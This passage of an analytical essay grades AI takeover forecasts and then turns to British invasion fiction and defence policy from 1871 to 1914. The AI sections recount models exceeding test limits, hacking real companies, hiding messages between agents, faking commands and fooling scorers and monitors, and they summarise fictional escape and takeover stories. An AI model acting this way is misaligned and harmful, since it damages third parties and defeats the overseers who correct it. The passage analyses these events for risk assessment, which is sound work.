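| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The story's and the survey's forecasts were both too high for SWE-bench scores and for public worry about AI. The story's revenue forecast looks much better than the survey's. It was about 10 percent too low for the leading company, while the survey's median was nearly 50 percent too low for three companies.

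However, the story's forecast was easier to make. The story came out in April 2025, while the survey gave people a revenue figure that was partly from August 2024. The story's forecast also covered only the leading company. OpenAI's revenue grew less than fourfold during 2025, but the three companies' combined revenue grew almost fivefold because Anthropic grew so fast. So the comparison is at most weak evidence that the story reflected better forecasting, and no evidence that writing a story was the reason.

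The two groups also weren't very different to begin with. Most of the survey's participants came through AI Digest, an organisation that Lifland co-founded, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Comparing the scenario with forecasts from people who don't share its authors' view of AI would be more informative.

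The State of AI Report, an annual review, has made about ten checkable predictions a year since 2018. Of the 69 it has graded, 33 were right and 13 partly right, a score of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half marks for the partly right ones. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario scored 54 percent, or 67 percent with half marks, and he was predicting up to three years ahead instead of one. But different people graded the two sets, and predictions chosen because they might fail are harder to get right than a story that includes growing hype. These scores therefore can't show whether writing scenarios improves forecasts. That would require giving both kinds of forecaster the same questions.

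Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a more aggressive forecast than *AI 2027*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6 percent.

#### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) is an essay rather than a scenario, but it makes many of the same predictions as *AI 2027*, including AI that can do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A live scorecard, posted in the discussion of an earlier evaluation called *How did Leo do?*, lists three of the essay's predictions as on track two years later: the growth of AI's abilities, the growth in computing and efficiency, and investment. It lists two as still open, human-level AI by 2027 and a formal American government project to build it. The one prediction it marks as wrong is that freely downloadable models would fall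 behind. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen were only about three to six months behind the best.

That one mistake could matter more for policy than the three successes. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to guard its companies' secrets so that China couldn't catch up. If anyone can download a nearly equal model a few months later, better security gains much less time than he thought. A defender could reply that the best models are still private, and that a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI starts improving itself quickly. Even so, being right about the pace of progress doesn't guarantee that a writer is right about the assumption behind the advice.

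### Research and mathematics in late 2026

In *AI 2027*, everything after early 2027 depends on AI research automation. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had a new method for forecasting it, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's best guess was that AI made them twice as fast, a speed-up of 2, and that the part above 1 doubled every five months. He expected that companies could do without human programmers once the speed-up reached 20. The part above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so companies would reach that point in May 2028.

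The present speed-up is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 times, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while staff at Anthropic estimated about 4 times in an internal survey. With the other inputs unchanged, the forecast date is autumn 2027 if the starting speed-up is 4 times and spring 2030 if it is 1.04 times. The team was encouraged that this method gave dates similar to those based on time horizons and revenue. But it acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing beliefs, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

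Coding is only part of research. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but already knew about the method. These results count heavily against the expectation that AI would be on the verge of replacing AI researchers in early 2027, though they cover only one task and models have been improving quickly.

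Progress in mathematics has been much faster than expected. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in the same branch of mathematics. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicted that at the end of 2027 AI still wouldn't be able to produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that this was more likely than not, which was too cautious about mathematics. If mathematics counts as science, the prediction failed more than a year before its deadline.

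Mathematicians and their software can check proofs, which makes it easier to train AI to find them. Much AI research involves slow, expensive experiments and judgements about which ideas are worth trying, so success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in AI research. It may still help, and some forecasters think it will. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November that progress in mathematics was a major reason he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years.

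### From pace to takeover

Events have tested the scenarios' predictions about benchmarks, revenue, computing power and products, but not the claims that AI will improve itself to superintelligence in about a year, that it will have goals nobody intended, or that it will take control.

Many of the early predictions also don't separate believers from sceptics. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Both groups could foresee that AI would get better at coding in 2025 and still disagree completely about 2030. So when such a prediction comes true, it is only slight evidence for the rest of the scenario.

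The predictions about AI's goals are especially hard to grade. In the story's late 2025, the leading company has a written list of rules for its AI but can't tell whether the AI has adopted them. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked the part about written rules as correct but admitted that it was already true when they published. They also predicted no more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which may be a counterexample, though it was partly responding to what users had asked. Neither result shows whether a more capable AI would deceive its makers.

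The product rule gives a rough idea of how much the good record on pace should affect an estimate of takeover. Suppose someone sees a 40 percent chance that AI automates AI research by 2030, a 30 percent chance that the resulting systems have dangerous goals, and a 50 percent chance that such systems then take control. The chance of takeover by this route is 6 percent. If this person raises the first number to 60 percent because of the record, the total rises to 9 percent. Faster progress might also raise the second number by leaving less time for safety research, but that is a prediction nobody has tested yet.

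Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, and deciding beforehand what evidence would change the plan. Their examples are AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI doing more than half of all AI research. AI companies could measure both long before anyone knows whether the endings of *AI 2027* are realistic, though they may be reluctant to share the results with competitors or regulators.

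## Routes to AI catastrophe that the best-known stories include and omit

The AI takeover in *AI 2027* depends on several conditions besides fast progress, and any of them could fail to hold.

AI research automation turns a lead of a few months into an enormous difference in ability and leaves people little time to check what they have built. The AI must also have goals its makers didn't intend, and the company's tests must miss them or find them too late. Races between companies and between the United States and China give the people in charge a reason to carry on when they see warning signs. China stays close by stealing the leading model. Human oversight then weakens because the AI does most of the research and advises the officials who are supposed to supervise it. Finally, the AI seizes power using the robots and laboratories that people have given it.

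When the committee in the story votes on whether to slow down, China is close behind largely because it stole OpenBrain's work. A longer lead would let the committee choose a longer pause. Better security would therefore make this story less likely, even though it wouldn't change the AI's goals.

### A takeover without spies or a vote

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable and runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 chips to work on famous unsolved math problems. Sable reasons in a form nobody at Galvanic can read and concludes that it would get more of what it wants by escaping the company's control.

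Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs secret copies of itself on other computers. The copies get money and manipulate people into helping them. Later, Sable releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors need AI to design their treatments and robots to replace the workers who have died, so they hand over more and more of the economy. Sable eventually becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs people.

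| Link | *AI 2027*, race ending | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| AI research automation | Drives the plot from early 2027 | Comes late, because Sable can't yet be sure a smarter AI would share its goals |
| Hidden goals | Staff find evidence, but the company carries on | Galvanic doesn't find out |
| Race | The main reason for carrying on | Mostly in the background |
| Theft of models | China steals one | Sable steals itself |
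| Loss of oversight | People hand over the work | Sable escapes first, and people come to depend on it later |
| Seizure of power | Robots first, then a biological weapon | A virus first, then robots |

If the second story is plausible, a takeover doesn't require Chinese spies, a committee's vote or a year of automated research. An agreement between the United States and China to slow down might prevent the events of *AI 2027*, but Galvanic could still build Sable unless the agreement also stopped training runs like Sable's. A government that knew only *AI 2027* might also concentrate on protecting AI companies from thieves and do too little to prevent an AI from escaping.

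Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer Sable as a forecast. They compare the problem to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can predict who will win but not the moves. This gives them an answer to Marcus's point about multiplying probabilities, since they claim to know only the ending. But it also means few events before the ending could count against their claim. Kokotajlo and colleagues made more specific predictions, so critics can now point to particular things they got wrong.

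The stories share two claims: that AI systems will have goals nobody intended, and that people won't be able to regain control once they notice. Anyone who rejects either claim has good reason to reject both stories, however different their plots.

### Routes without an AI takeover

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI dangers by cause. People can misuse AI, AI systems can pursue the wrong goals, or AI's effects on society can cause harm even though no particular system misbehaves. *AI 2027* and the Sable story are mainly about AI systems with the wrong goals. Other researchers think the greater danger comes from other causes, or that catastrophe is unlikely from any cause.

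#### Gradual loss of human influence

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe the slowest route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, that need weakens. Institutions could then drift away from what people want, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. States that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent, because they can neglect their citizens when they hardly need their taxes.

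On this view, people would notice that elections, strikes and boycotts had less effect each year, but there may be no escape, attack or decisive vote. Such a gradual change is hard, though not impossible, to turn into an exciting story. Grey and Segerie include, alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario called "The Production Web", in which automated companies trade more and more with each other until nobody can stop them.

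#### Concentration of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about the danger that obedient AI could help someone seize a country. Anyone attempting this has always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but a leader with enough AI systems could do without them. The head of an AI company could also train its models to be secretly loyal to one person, and governments might then put those models in charge of weapons or administration.

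Preventing AI from developing unintended goals wouldn't block this route and could make it easier, because a would-be dictator also wants AI that follows instructions. People who fear this route expect a few leaders to keep the best models for themselves, with nobody else able to check what instructions the models have.

*AI 2027* includes the danger of concentrated power in its hopeful ending, where the company makes its AI safe and a small committee ends up controlling a superintelligence. Readers relieved that humanity survives may not notice how few people are now in charge.

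#### Misuse

People who worry most about misuse, such as the biologist Kevin Esvelt, point out that one malicious person with a capable AI assistant might do what once took a team of experts. They expect the danger to grow with the number of people who can use such abilities, so it would probably jump when safeguards fail or somebody releases a powerful model for anyone to download.

Small-scale misuse of AI is already common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological misuse. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who built a team of agents from a coding chatbot and a set of instructions. The agents compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours and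 fixed some of their own technical problems without an operator.

In *AI 2027*, the cheap model that OpenBrain sells to the public could teach an amateur to design a biological weapon if somebody retrained it for that purpose. OpenBrain keeps the model on its own servers, no attack follows, and the story turns to other events.

#### Accidents in ordinary use

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complicated and tightly connected, because small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. Scott Sagan used this theory in his work on nuclear false alarms. The theory suggests that the damage from an AI failure depends largely on what the system is connected to, so a fairly stupid AI that controls a power grid could do more harm than a brilliant one that only answers questions.

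Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes the other routes more likely and more severe, not as a route of their own. That distinction seems a little too neat, since the faulty chip of 1980 could conceivably have helped to start a war without anyone intending harm.

#### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the premise of the takeover stories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Models may improve quickly in the laboratory, but hospitals, banks and governments still have to reorganise their work around AI, which takes decades. In dangerous settings, regulation and the consequences of failure slow adoption further. They expect many people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI, and they don't think greater intelligence automatically brings power.

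Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to reach superhuman scores on many tests for years while the economy changes much more slowly. They take misuse and accidents seriously, and recommend making society better at absorbing them. They object to restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those few never making a mistake. So a policy meant to prevent a takeover could make another disaster more likely.

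### What happened in 2026

In 2026, four AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests.

#### Claude

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

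Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it recognised the mistake, but it usually kept attacking when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the test, so stopping may have been luck.

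Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python programmers install software from. It needed an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

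The model's written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue.

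These incidents look most like accidents, with a contribution from misaligned goals. A human error made the harm possible, and the models then caused it while pursuing their assigned tasks. A takeover story requires goals beyond the task, coordination between agents and attempts to hide evidence, and Anthropic found none of these.

One finding does resemble the loss of oversight in the stories. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

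#### Meta and Google

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a security flaw at another company. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Gemini got into protected systems at three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and using login details from a public repository in the other two. A Google vice-president said Gemini stopped each time it recognised that the companies were real.

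The Meta and Google cases add less evidence than the number of companies suggests. Both companies used the same testing contractor, Irregular, which attributed the incidents to the same fault that had affected Anthropic's tests, so they are closer to one accident at several companies than to several independent accidents. The difference in the models' behavior once they were online is more interesting. If Google's account is right, Gemini stopped at a point where Mythos 5 kept going, and a faulty internet setting can't explain that difference.

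#### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much closer to a takeover story. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws. The test gave them no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

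METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated independently and found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. The agents already had a trick for getting the answers to the test, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had got them in the intended way. OpenAI had at first believed that the agents were trying to get the answers.

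OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but they found ways to leave each other messages. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

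Most of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, when agents in a separate test found keys the first group had left behind and used them to take control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

The attack included unintended goals, cooperation between copies, concealment and a failure of oversight. Sable's escape begins in a similar way. But the agents in the attack were trying to pass a test, and they did little to fool human investigators or plan for the long term. The attack also required neither superintelligence nor theft by a foreign state.

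One investigator wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. That is a useful warning from someone who saw the evidence, but there is no agreed way to measure such distances. Going from cheating on a test to wanting lasting power may be a much bigger step than going from editing a test file to attacking Hugging Face.

Defenders of the accident route, or of AI as a normal technology, could point out that ordinary security staff stopped the attack and that companies can learn to contain their tests better. This point is weaker here than in the cases involving Irregular, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and they broke out by themselves.

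None of these incidents was misuse in the usual sense, although the companies had told the models to hack something and had removed safeguards for that purpose. The incidents also provide almost no evidence about concentration of power or gradual loss of influence. Lists of incidents will tend to make the dramatic routes look more important than the slow ones, because a break-in has a date and a victim who can report it, whereas nobody files a report when voters slowly lose influence over their government.

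### Do dramatic accounts narrow the options?

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that influential accounts of AI make a bad future look fixed unless everybody adopts the writer's remedy, with little in between. They find this pattern in one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president is Soares, warns of extinction and wants a global "off switch" for AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen promises abundance if governments don't interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute expects AI to deepen injustice unless communities resist it. Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to watch how AI systems perform in use and adjust the rules as they learn.

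The charge is plausible, but Oldenburg and Papyshev have limited evidence for it. All three texts are manifestos, which people write to recommend one thing, and *AI 2027* isn't among them. They also acknowledge that they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers. The transport workshops are better evidence of narrowing, because experts who worked through a single scenario shifted their support towards projects that suited it.

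Kokotajlo and colleagues can reply that they asked readers to "debate and counter this scenario" and offered prizes for alternatives. They have also published some themselves. The AI Futures Project has published a piece on several superhuman AIs competing for control, and another on the common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. In its second long scenario, *AI 2040*, governments prevent the disaster.

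This answers the accusation of dogmatism well, but it only partly answers the charge of narrowing. The two endings of *AI 2027* start from roughly the same premises. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't intervened. The stories differ much more in how people respond to fast research automation than in what the danger is. A reader could study all of them and still think little about a slow loss of human influence. But a few stories can't be expected to cover every route, and people who fear a different one can write their own.

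A more systematic method doesn't remove the problem either. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether 20 or more countries sign a binding safety agreement. Of the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

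Those judgements also narrow the options. The team considered misaligned goals a less critical problem in futures where AI hasn't automated research, because the systems would be less capable. Yet the models that attacked Hugging Face had probably not reached the threefold threshold. The team also left job losses out of its nine questions because it saw them mostly as a consequence of other things. That is reasonable for a list of causes, but for anyone worried about gradual loss of influence, job losses are the first step in that process.

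### Signs to look for by 2028

Much of the best-known writing about AI catastrophe is about takeover. Several developments could show by 2028 that another route deserves more of the attention. Some of the thresholds below come from CFG's definitions, though its team wrote them to build scenarios, not to choose between routes.

| Route | What would count in its favour by 2028 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Agents keep a hidden operation running for weeks, for purposes unrelated to any task |
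| Gradual loss of influence | AI raises American unemployment by five percentage points, and officials can no longer overrule automated decisions in practice |
| Concentration of power | One developer is at least a year ahead, and only a few people can use or inspect its best models |
| Misuse | Safeguards fail to prevent an attack that does more than $100 billion of damage |
| Accidents | Serious failures spread through hospitals or power grids although no AI pursued a goal of its own |
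| Normal technology | The speed-up in AI research stays below threefold, adoption stays slow, and better containment makes break-ins rarer |

The first row will get an early test. In August 2026, the same investigator expected that agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. If they still can't by 2028, despite much better models, the takeover stories will look less urgent.

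Failure to find such an operation would be harder to interpret, because a successful one would stay hidden. Tests of later Claude models illustrate the difficulty. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to do serious harm about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring what they would do in the real world.

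Auditors could make a negative result more informative by practising on models with hidden goals deliberately trained into them. Suppose they find the planted goal 80 percent of the time, then find nothing in five ordinary models. If all five had hidden goals as easy to find as the planted ones, and the audits were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be about 0.03 percent. If the five models came from one company and hid their goals in the same way, the chance could be as high as 20 percent.

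A government that waits for the misuse threshold of $100 billion in damage will have waited too long. Misuse attempts that companies block are a better guide, especially attempts to make biological weapons, and companies such as Anthropic already collect that information. Unemployment is easy to measure, but economists will disagree about how much of any rise AI caused. The sign of concentrated power may be the hardest to see from outside, because a company that reserved its best model for a few people would have little reason to announce it.

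## Invasion stories and British defence policy, 1871–1914

Ministers, admirals and generals read the invasion stories, and some left records of what they thought and did. These records show a few effects on policy, most of them smaller than either admirers or critics of the stories have claimed.

### Gladstone and "The Battle of Dorking"

In September 1871 Gladstone told a working men's Liberal association at Whitby that stories like "The Battle of Dorking" made Britain look ridiculous abroad and led in practice to "the spending of more and more of your money". Kirkwood (2012) reprints the passage in *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain*. In another speech that autumn, reported in The Spectator, Gladstone said he felt little more charity towards spreading panics than towards spreading smallpox or cattle plague.

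The army's budget doesn't support his fear. The large increase came in February 1871, three months before the story appeared, because the war between France and Germany had already alarmed the government. The next year's budget was smaller. Chesney also failed to fill the ranks of the Volunteers, the part-time soldiers who lose the battle in his story. Morrison (2025), in *Staging the state of exception*, quotes Melby's judgement that their recruitment remained "disastrous".

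Kirkwood goes further and traces the army's exercises that September to the story. Almost 33,000 men took part, and the climax came in the range of hills where Chesney had set his battle. The place and timing fit, but the army had a simpler reason to hold the exercises. Prussia had just shown how well a trained army could fight, and the attacking infantry used Prussian tactics. The hills were an obvious choice because they lie between the Sussex coast and London, and Chesney, an army engineer, probably chose them for the same reason.

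By 1903 the army had built thirteen forts around London, three of which overlooked the fictional battlefield. Kirkwood finds this striking but admits that here too nobody can show a direct link between the story and forts completed decades later. The War Office gave up the forts in 1906.

The effect on debate is much easier to show. In August 1871 the Marquess of Hertford, a Conservative, told the House of Lords that Prussia had needed a defeat at Jena before it adopted compulsory service, and that he hoped Britain wouldn't need a Battle of Dorking first. Six years later Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer and MP, still used the story to introduce an argument about torpedoes.

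Military professionals took *The Battle of Dorking* seriously enough to argue about its details. Matin (2011), in *Scrutinizing The Battle of Dorking*, finds some of the sharpest assessments at the Royal United Service Institution, where officers met to discuss their profession. The Liberal MP William Vernon Harcourt, who had already told readers of *The Times* that he was more afraid of a hansom cab than of a German, gave a lecture there in May 1872 on the difficulty of invading Britain.

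Harcourt said Britain had needed 400 ships to carry its army to the Crimea in 1854. An army engineer, Captain Robert Horne, looked up the official report and told *The Times* that the true number was less than a quarter of that. Chesney's brother Charles, a military historian, added that Harcourt was assuming the fleet would always be manned, together and in the right place. Harcourt eventually said he had only wanted to draw out the experts. The argument corrected a number that had made invasion look harder than it was, but it didn't show that a German invasion was likely.

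### Three inquiries into invasion

In 1902 Arthur Balfour's Conservative government set up the Committee of Imperial Defence, which brought ministers together with the heads of the army and navy. The committee investigated the danger of invasion three times before the war.

| Inquiry | Main enemy considered | Pressure for an inquiry | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903–05 | France | The army and navy disagreed about home defence | A landing large enough to threaten Britain's independence is impossible |
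| 1907–08 | Germany | Lord Roberts and his allies | Invasion is impracticable while the navy is supreme, but the home army should be large enough that an invader would need about 70,000 men |
| 1913–14 | Germany | Renewed doubts about whether the navy could stop a landing | Much the same, with two regular divisions to stay at home |

The figure of 70,000 men mattered because an invasion force that large would need so many ships that the navy could hardly miss it. A small home army might tempt the Germans to send a smaller force, which would have a better chance of getting past the navy.

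#### The Admiralty investigates a novel

While the first inquiry was under way, the navy investigated whether the German invasion in Childers's *The Riddle of the Sands* could work. According to Moran and Johnson's *In the Service of Empire*, MPs from the east coast had pressed Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, to find out. Selborne asked naval intelligence, which sent a couple of experts to look at the German coast. They found shallow water and too few roads and railways. The Germans would also have had to build so many wharves and sheds that they couldn't have kept the plan secret. Prince Louis of Battenberg, the director of naval intelligence, thought the book was excellent as a novel but "rubbish" as a war plan.

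This is probably the clearest case of an invasion novel prompting official action, and the action was sensible. Childers described a particular route in enough detail for specialists to check it, and they did so with little effort.

Moran and Johnson go further and say that the book had a profound effect on naval policy, but they offer little evidence. According to aan de Wiel, in *German Invasion and Spy Scares in Ireland, 1890s-1914*, Churchill later credited the book with the creation of several northern bases. But the Admiralty had announced the site of one of them, on the Firth of Forth, a few weeks before the book came out, and Childers had to add a postscript saying so.

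Childers meant the book as a warning about a German attack on Britain, but it did help the armed forces plan for an attack on Germany, which he hadn't intended. In 1906 the War Office was considering raids on the German coast and found that its charts were badly out of date. One of its officers asked Childers about harbours, beaches and defences, and he supplied what he could. In 1910 the Germans caught two British officers spying on the same coast, and one of them told the court that he had read the novel three times.

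#### Lord Roberts and the *Daily Mail*

Newspapers and fiction may have done more to bring about the second inquiry. Roberts, a former commander-in-chief and a national hero, left the Committee of Imperial Defence in November 1905 to campaign for compulsory military training. The following March, the *Daily Mail* began serialising Le Queux's *The Invasion of 1910*, with a recommendation from Roberts at the top of each instalment. The prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, called Le Queux a "pernicious scaremonger".

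Moran and Johnson write that public pressure caused Campbell-Bannerman to appoint the inquiry. That pressure may have helped, but the inquiry didn't begin until November 1907, 20 months after the serial started. Meanwhile, Roberts and his allies, including the military correspondent of *The Times*, had given a detailed case to Balfour, by then leader of the opposition, who passed it to the committee. A government could ignore a newspaper serial more easily than a request from a former prime minister and a former head of the army.

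Herbert Asquith, Campbell-Bannerman's successor as prime minister, chaired the inquiry, which met 16 times. On the first day, Roberts described an invasion much like the one in the serial. The committee rejected most of his argument but accepted that Britain needed a substantial force at home. This gave later governments a reason to keep regular troops out of a war in Europe.

By the third inquiry, officials had better evidence than a novel. In naval manoeuvres in the summer of 1913, Admiral John Jellicoe commanded the attacking side and managed to land troops on the east coast. An exercise can't reproduce a war, but in this one the defending admirals were trying to stop the landing. The committee still thought a full invasion very unlikely, but advised keeping two of the army's six regular infantry divisions at home.

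Roberts never saw Parliament introduce conscription, the policy he most wanted. It did so only in January 1916, after 17 months of war, and by then the army needed the men for France.

### The search for German spies

Le Queux had more success with spy stories. In February 1909 the *Weekly News* advertised his new serial, *Spies of the Kaiser*, by offering £10 to readers who sent in accounts of their own encounters with foreign agents. The advertisement suggested that they might have seen spies preparing photographs, charts and plans. Many readers wrote in. Le Queux forwarded their letters to James Edmonds, who ran a small counter-intelligence section at the War Office and wanted more money for it.

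Edmonds had been trying for some time to interest Richard Haldane, the minister for war. In March 1909 Haldane chaired the first meeting of a subcommittee on foreign espionage, with Edmonds as its main witness. According to Morrison, Edmonds admitted that the police had never reported a case of espionage to the War Office, and that he had no direct evidence of German plans for sabotage. But he had figures that seemed to show a rapidly growing danger:

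| Period | Reported cases of German espionage |
|---|---|
| 1907 | 5 |
| 1908 | 47 |
| January–March 1909 | 24 |

At the rate of early 1909, there would have been 96 cases in a year. But Edmonds was counting reports, and a newspaper had just offered a prize for them, so the number could have risen just as quickly if there had been no spies in Britain. Moran and Johnson found that five of the 24 cases came from Le Queux, whom Edmonds didn't name. One concerned a cyclist who had been looking at a map in a country lane and swore in German when Le Queux nearly ran him over.

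The subcommittee reported that the evidence left "no doubt" that Germany had an extensive spy system in Britain. The government set up the Secret Service Bureau later that year, and its two halves became MI5, which works inside Britain, and MI6, which works abroad.

The link between fiction and policy is stronger here than anywhere else before 1914, because a novelist's material was part of the committee's evidence. It is less certain that this material changed anyone's mind. In July 1908 Haldane had told Parliament that there was "not the slightest evidence" of a large spy network. At the subcommittee's first meeting, before it had seen Edmonds's list of cases, he said that Germans were clearly doing a great deal of reconnaissance. These statements don't quite contradict each other, since a few travelling officers could do a lot of reconnaissance without a network, but Morrison attributes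 the shift to a change in Haldane's view of the political climate.

A letter Haldane wrote in 1909 supports this. He called the stories of German plots that reached the War Office "almost always ridiculous", but worried about the nervousness behind them. He had created an Expeditionary Force to fight overseas, and a frightened public might not let it leave. He also complained that Roberts's warnings were making it harder to improve relations with Germany. On this reading, the public's fear of spies influenced Haldane more than evidence that spies existed.

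#### Five thousand or twenty?

Moran and Johnson put the real German network at no more than 20 poorly trained agents, so Le Queux's figure of more than 5,000 was at least 250 times too high. Aan de Wiel points out that German army intelligence was concentrating on France and Russia, so it wasn't operating in Britain. The German navy did run agents there, but few Germans living in Britain would help, so the navy's spymaster had to recruit criminals, some straight out of prison.

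Historians disagree about how many of these agents the authorities caught when war began. MI5 long claimed that the police had arrested 21 of the 22 agents it knew about. The historian Nicholas Hiley argues that this round-up was largely a later invention, while Christopher Andrew, who wrote MI5's authorised history, defends it. The dispute matters for MI5's reputation, but Le Queux's figure was far too high on either account.

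Early in the war, the home secretary pointed out that enemy spies had not committed a single act of sabotage. Le Queux replied that the time wasn't yet ripe. He could have given that answer however long the country went without sabotage, so the lack of it could never count as evidence against him.

#### What came of the false evidence

Britain had real reasons to want an intelligence service. Cambridge University Library mentions how little the government knew about German plans, and the half of the Bureau that became MI6 was meant to discover them. Aan de Wiel adds that there was some genuine German intrigue. From 1906 an Irish-American republican corresponded secretly with an adviser to the Kaiser, who wanted to know how many Irishmen served in the Royal Navy. But the British don't seem to have known about these letters, and the Dublin police learned of other contacts only in 1912. With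 hindsight, this intrigue helps to justify the Bureau, but it can't have been among the subcommittee's reasons for recommending it in 1909.

Moran and Johnson suggest that without Le Queux the Bureau might have come months or years later. That seems about right, since the growing rivalry with Germany would probably have led Britain to create an intelligence service before long even without the spy scare. The Bureau was also cheap. Vernon Kell, who ran the domestic half, started with a tiny budget and two staff.

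But the belief in thousands of spies also affected what the Bureau did and what powers it received. Morrison found two Germans in Kell's early reports who were suspected because they often drove to the coast, and a third who was suspected because of the way he held his reins. The Bureau did deal with some real agents, though not always honestly. It paid a Portsmouth barber £30 for helping to trap one of them, William Klare. In the barber's shop, someone offered Klare a secret report on torpedoes, and the police arrested him with it.

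Edmonds had also brought the subcommittee a draft of a new secrecy law. Parliament hurried the Official Secrets Act through in 1911. The act let courts convict people of spying on the basis of their conduct or known character, without proof of any particular harmful act. In some cases the accused had to prove that their purpose was innocent. Kell also wanted censorship and military trials for civilians in wartime. Liberal ministers resisted most of his proposals until August 1914, when Parliament passed emergency laws within days of the outbreak of war.

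A small office that collected information about Germany was worth having even if Le Queux was wrong. The case for making it much easier to convict people depended far more on his army of spies being real, and twenty incompetent agents were a poor reason to weaken the presumption of innocence.

### August 1914

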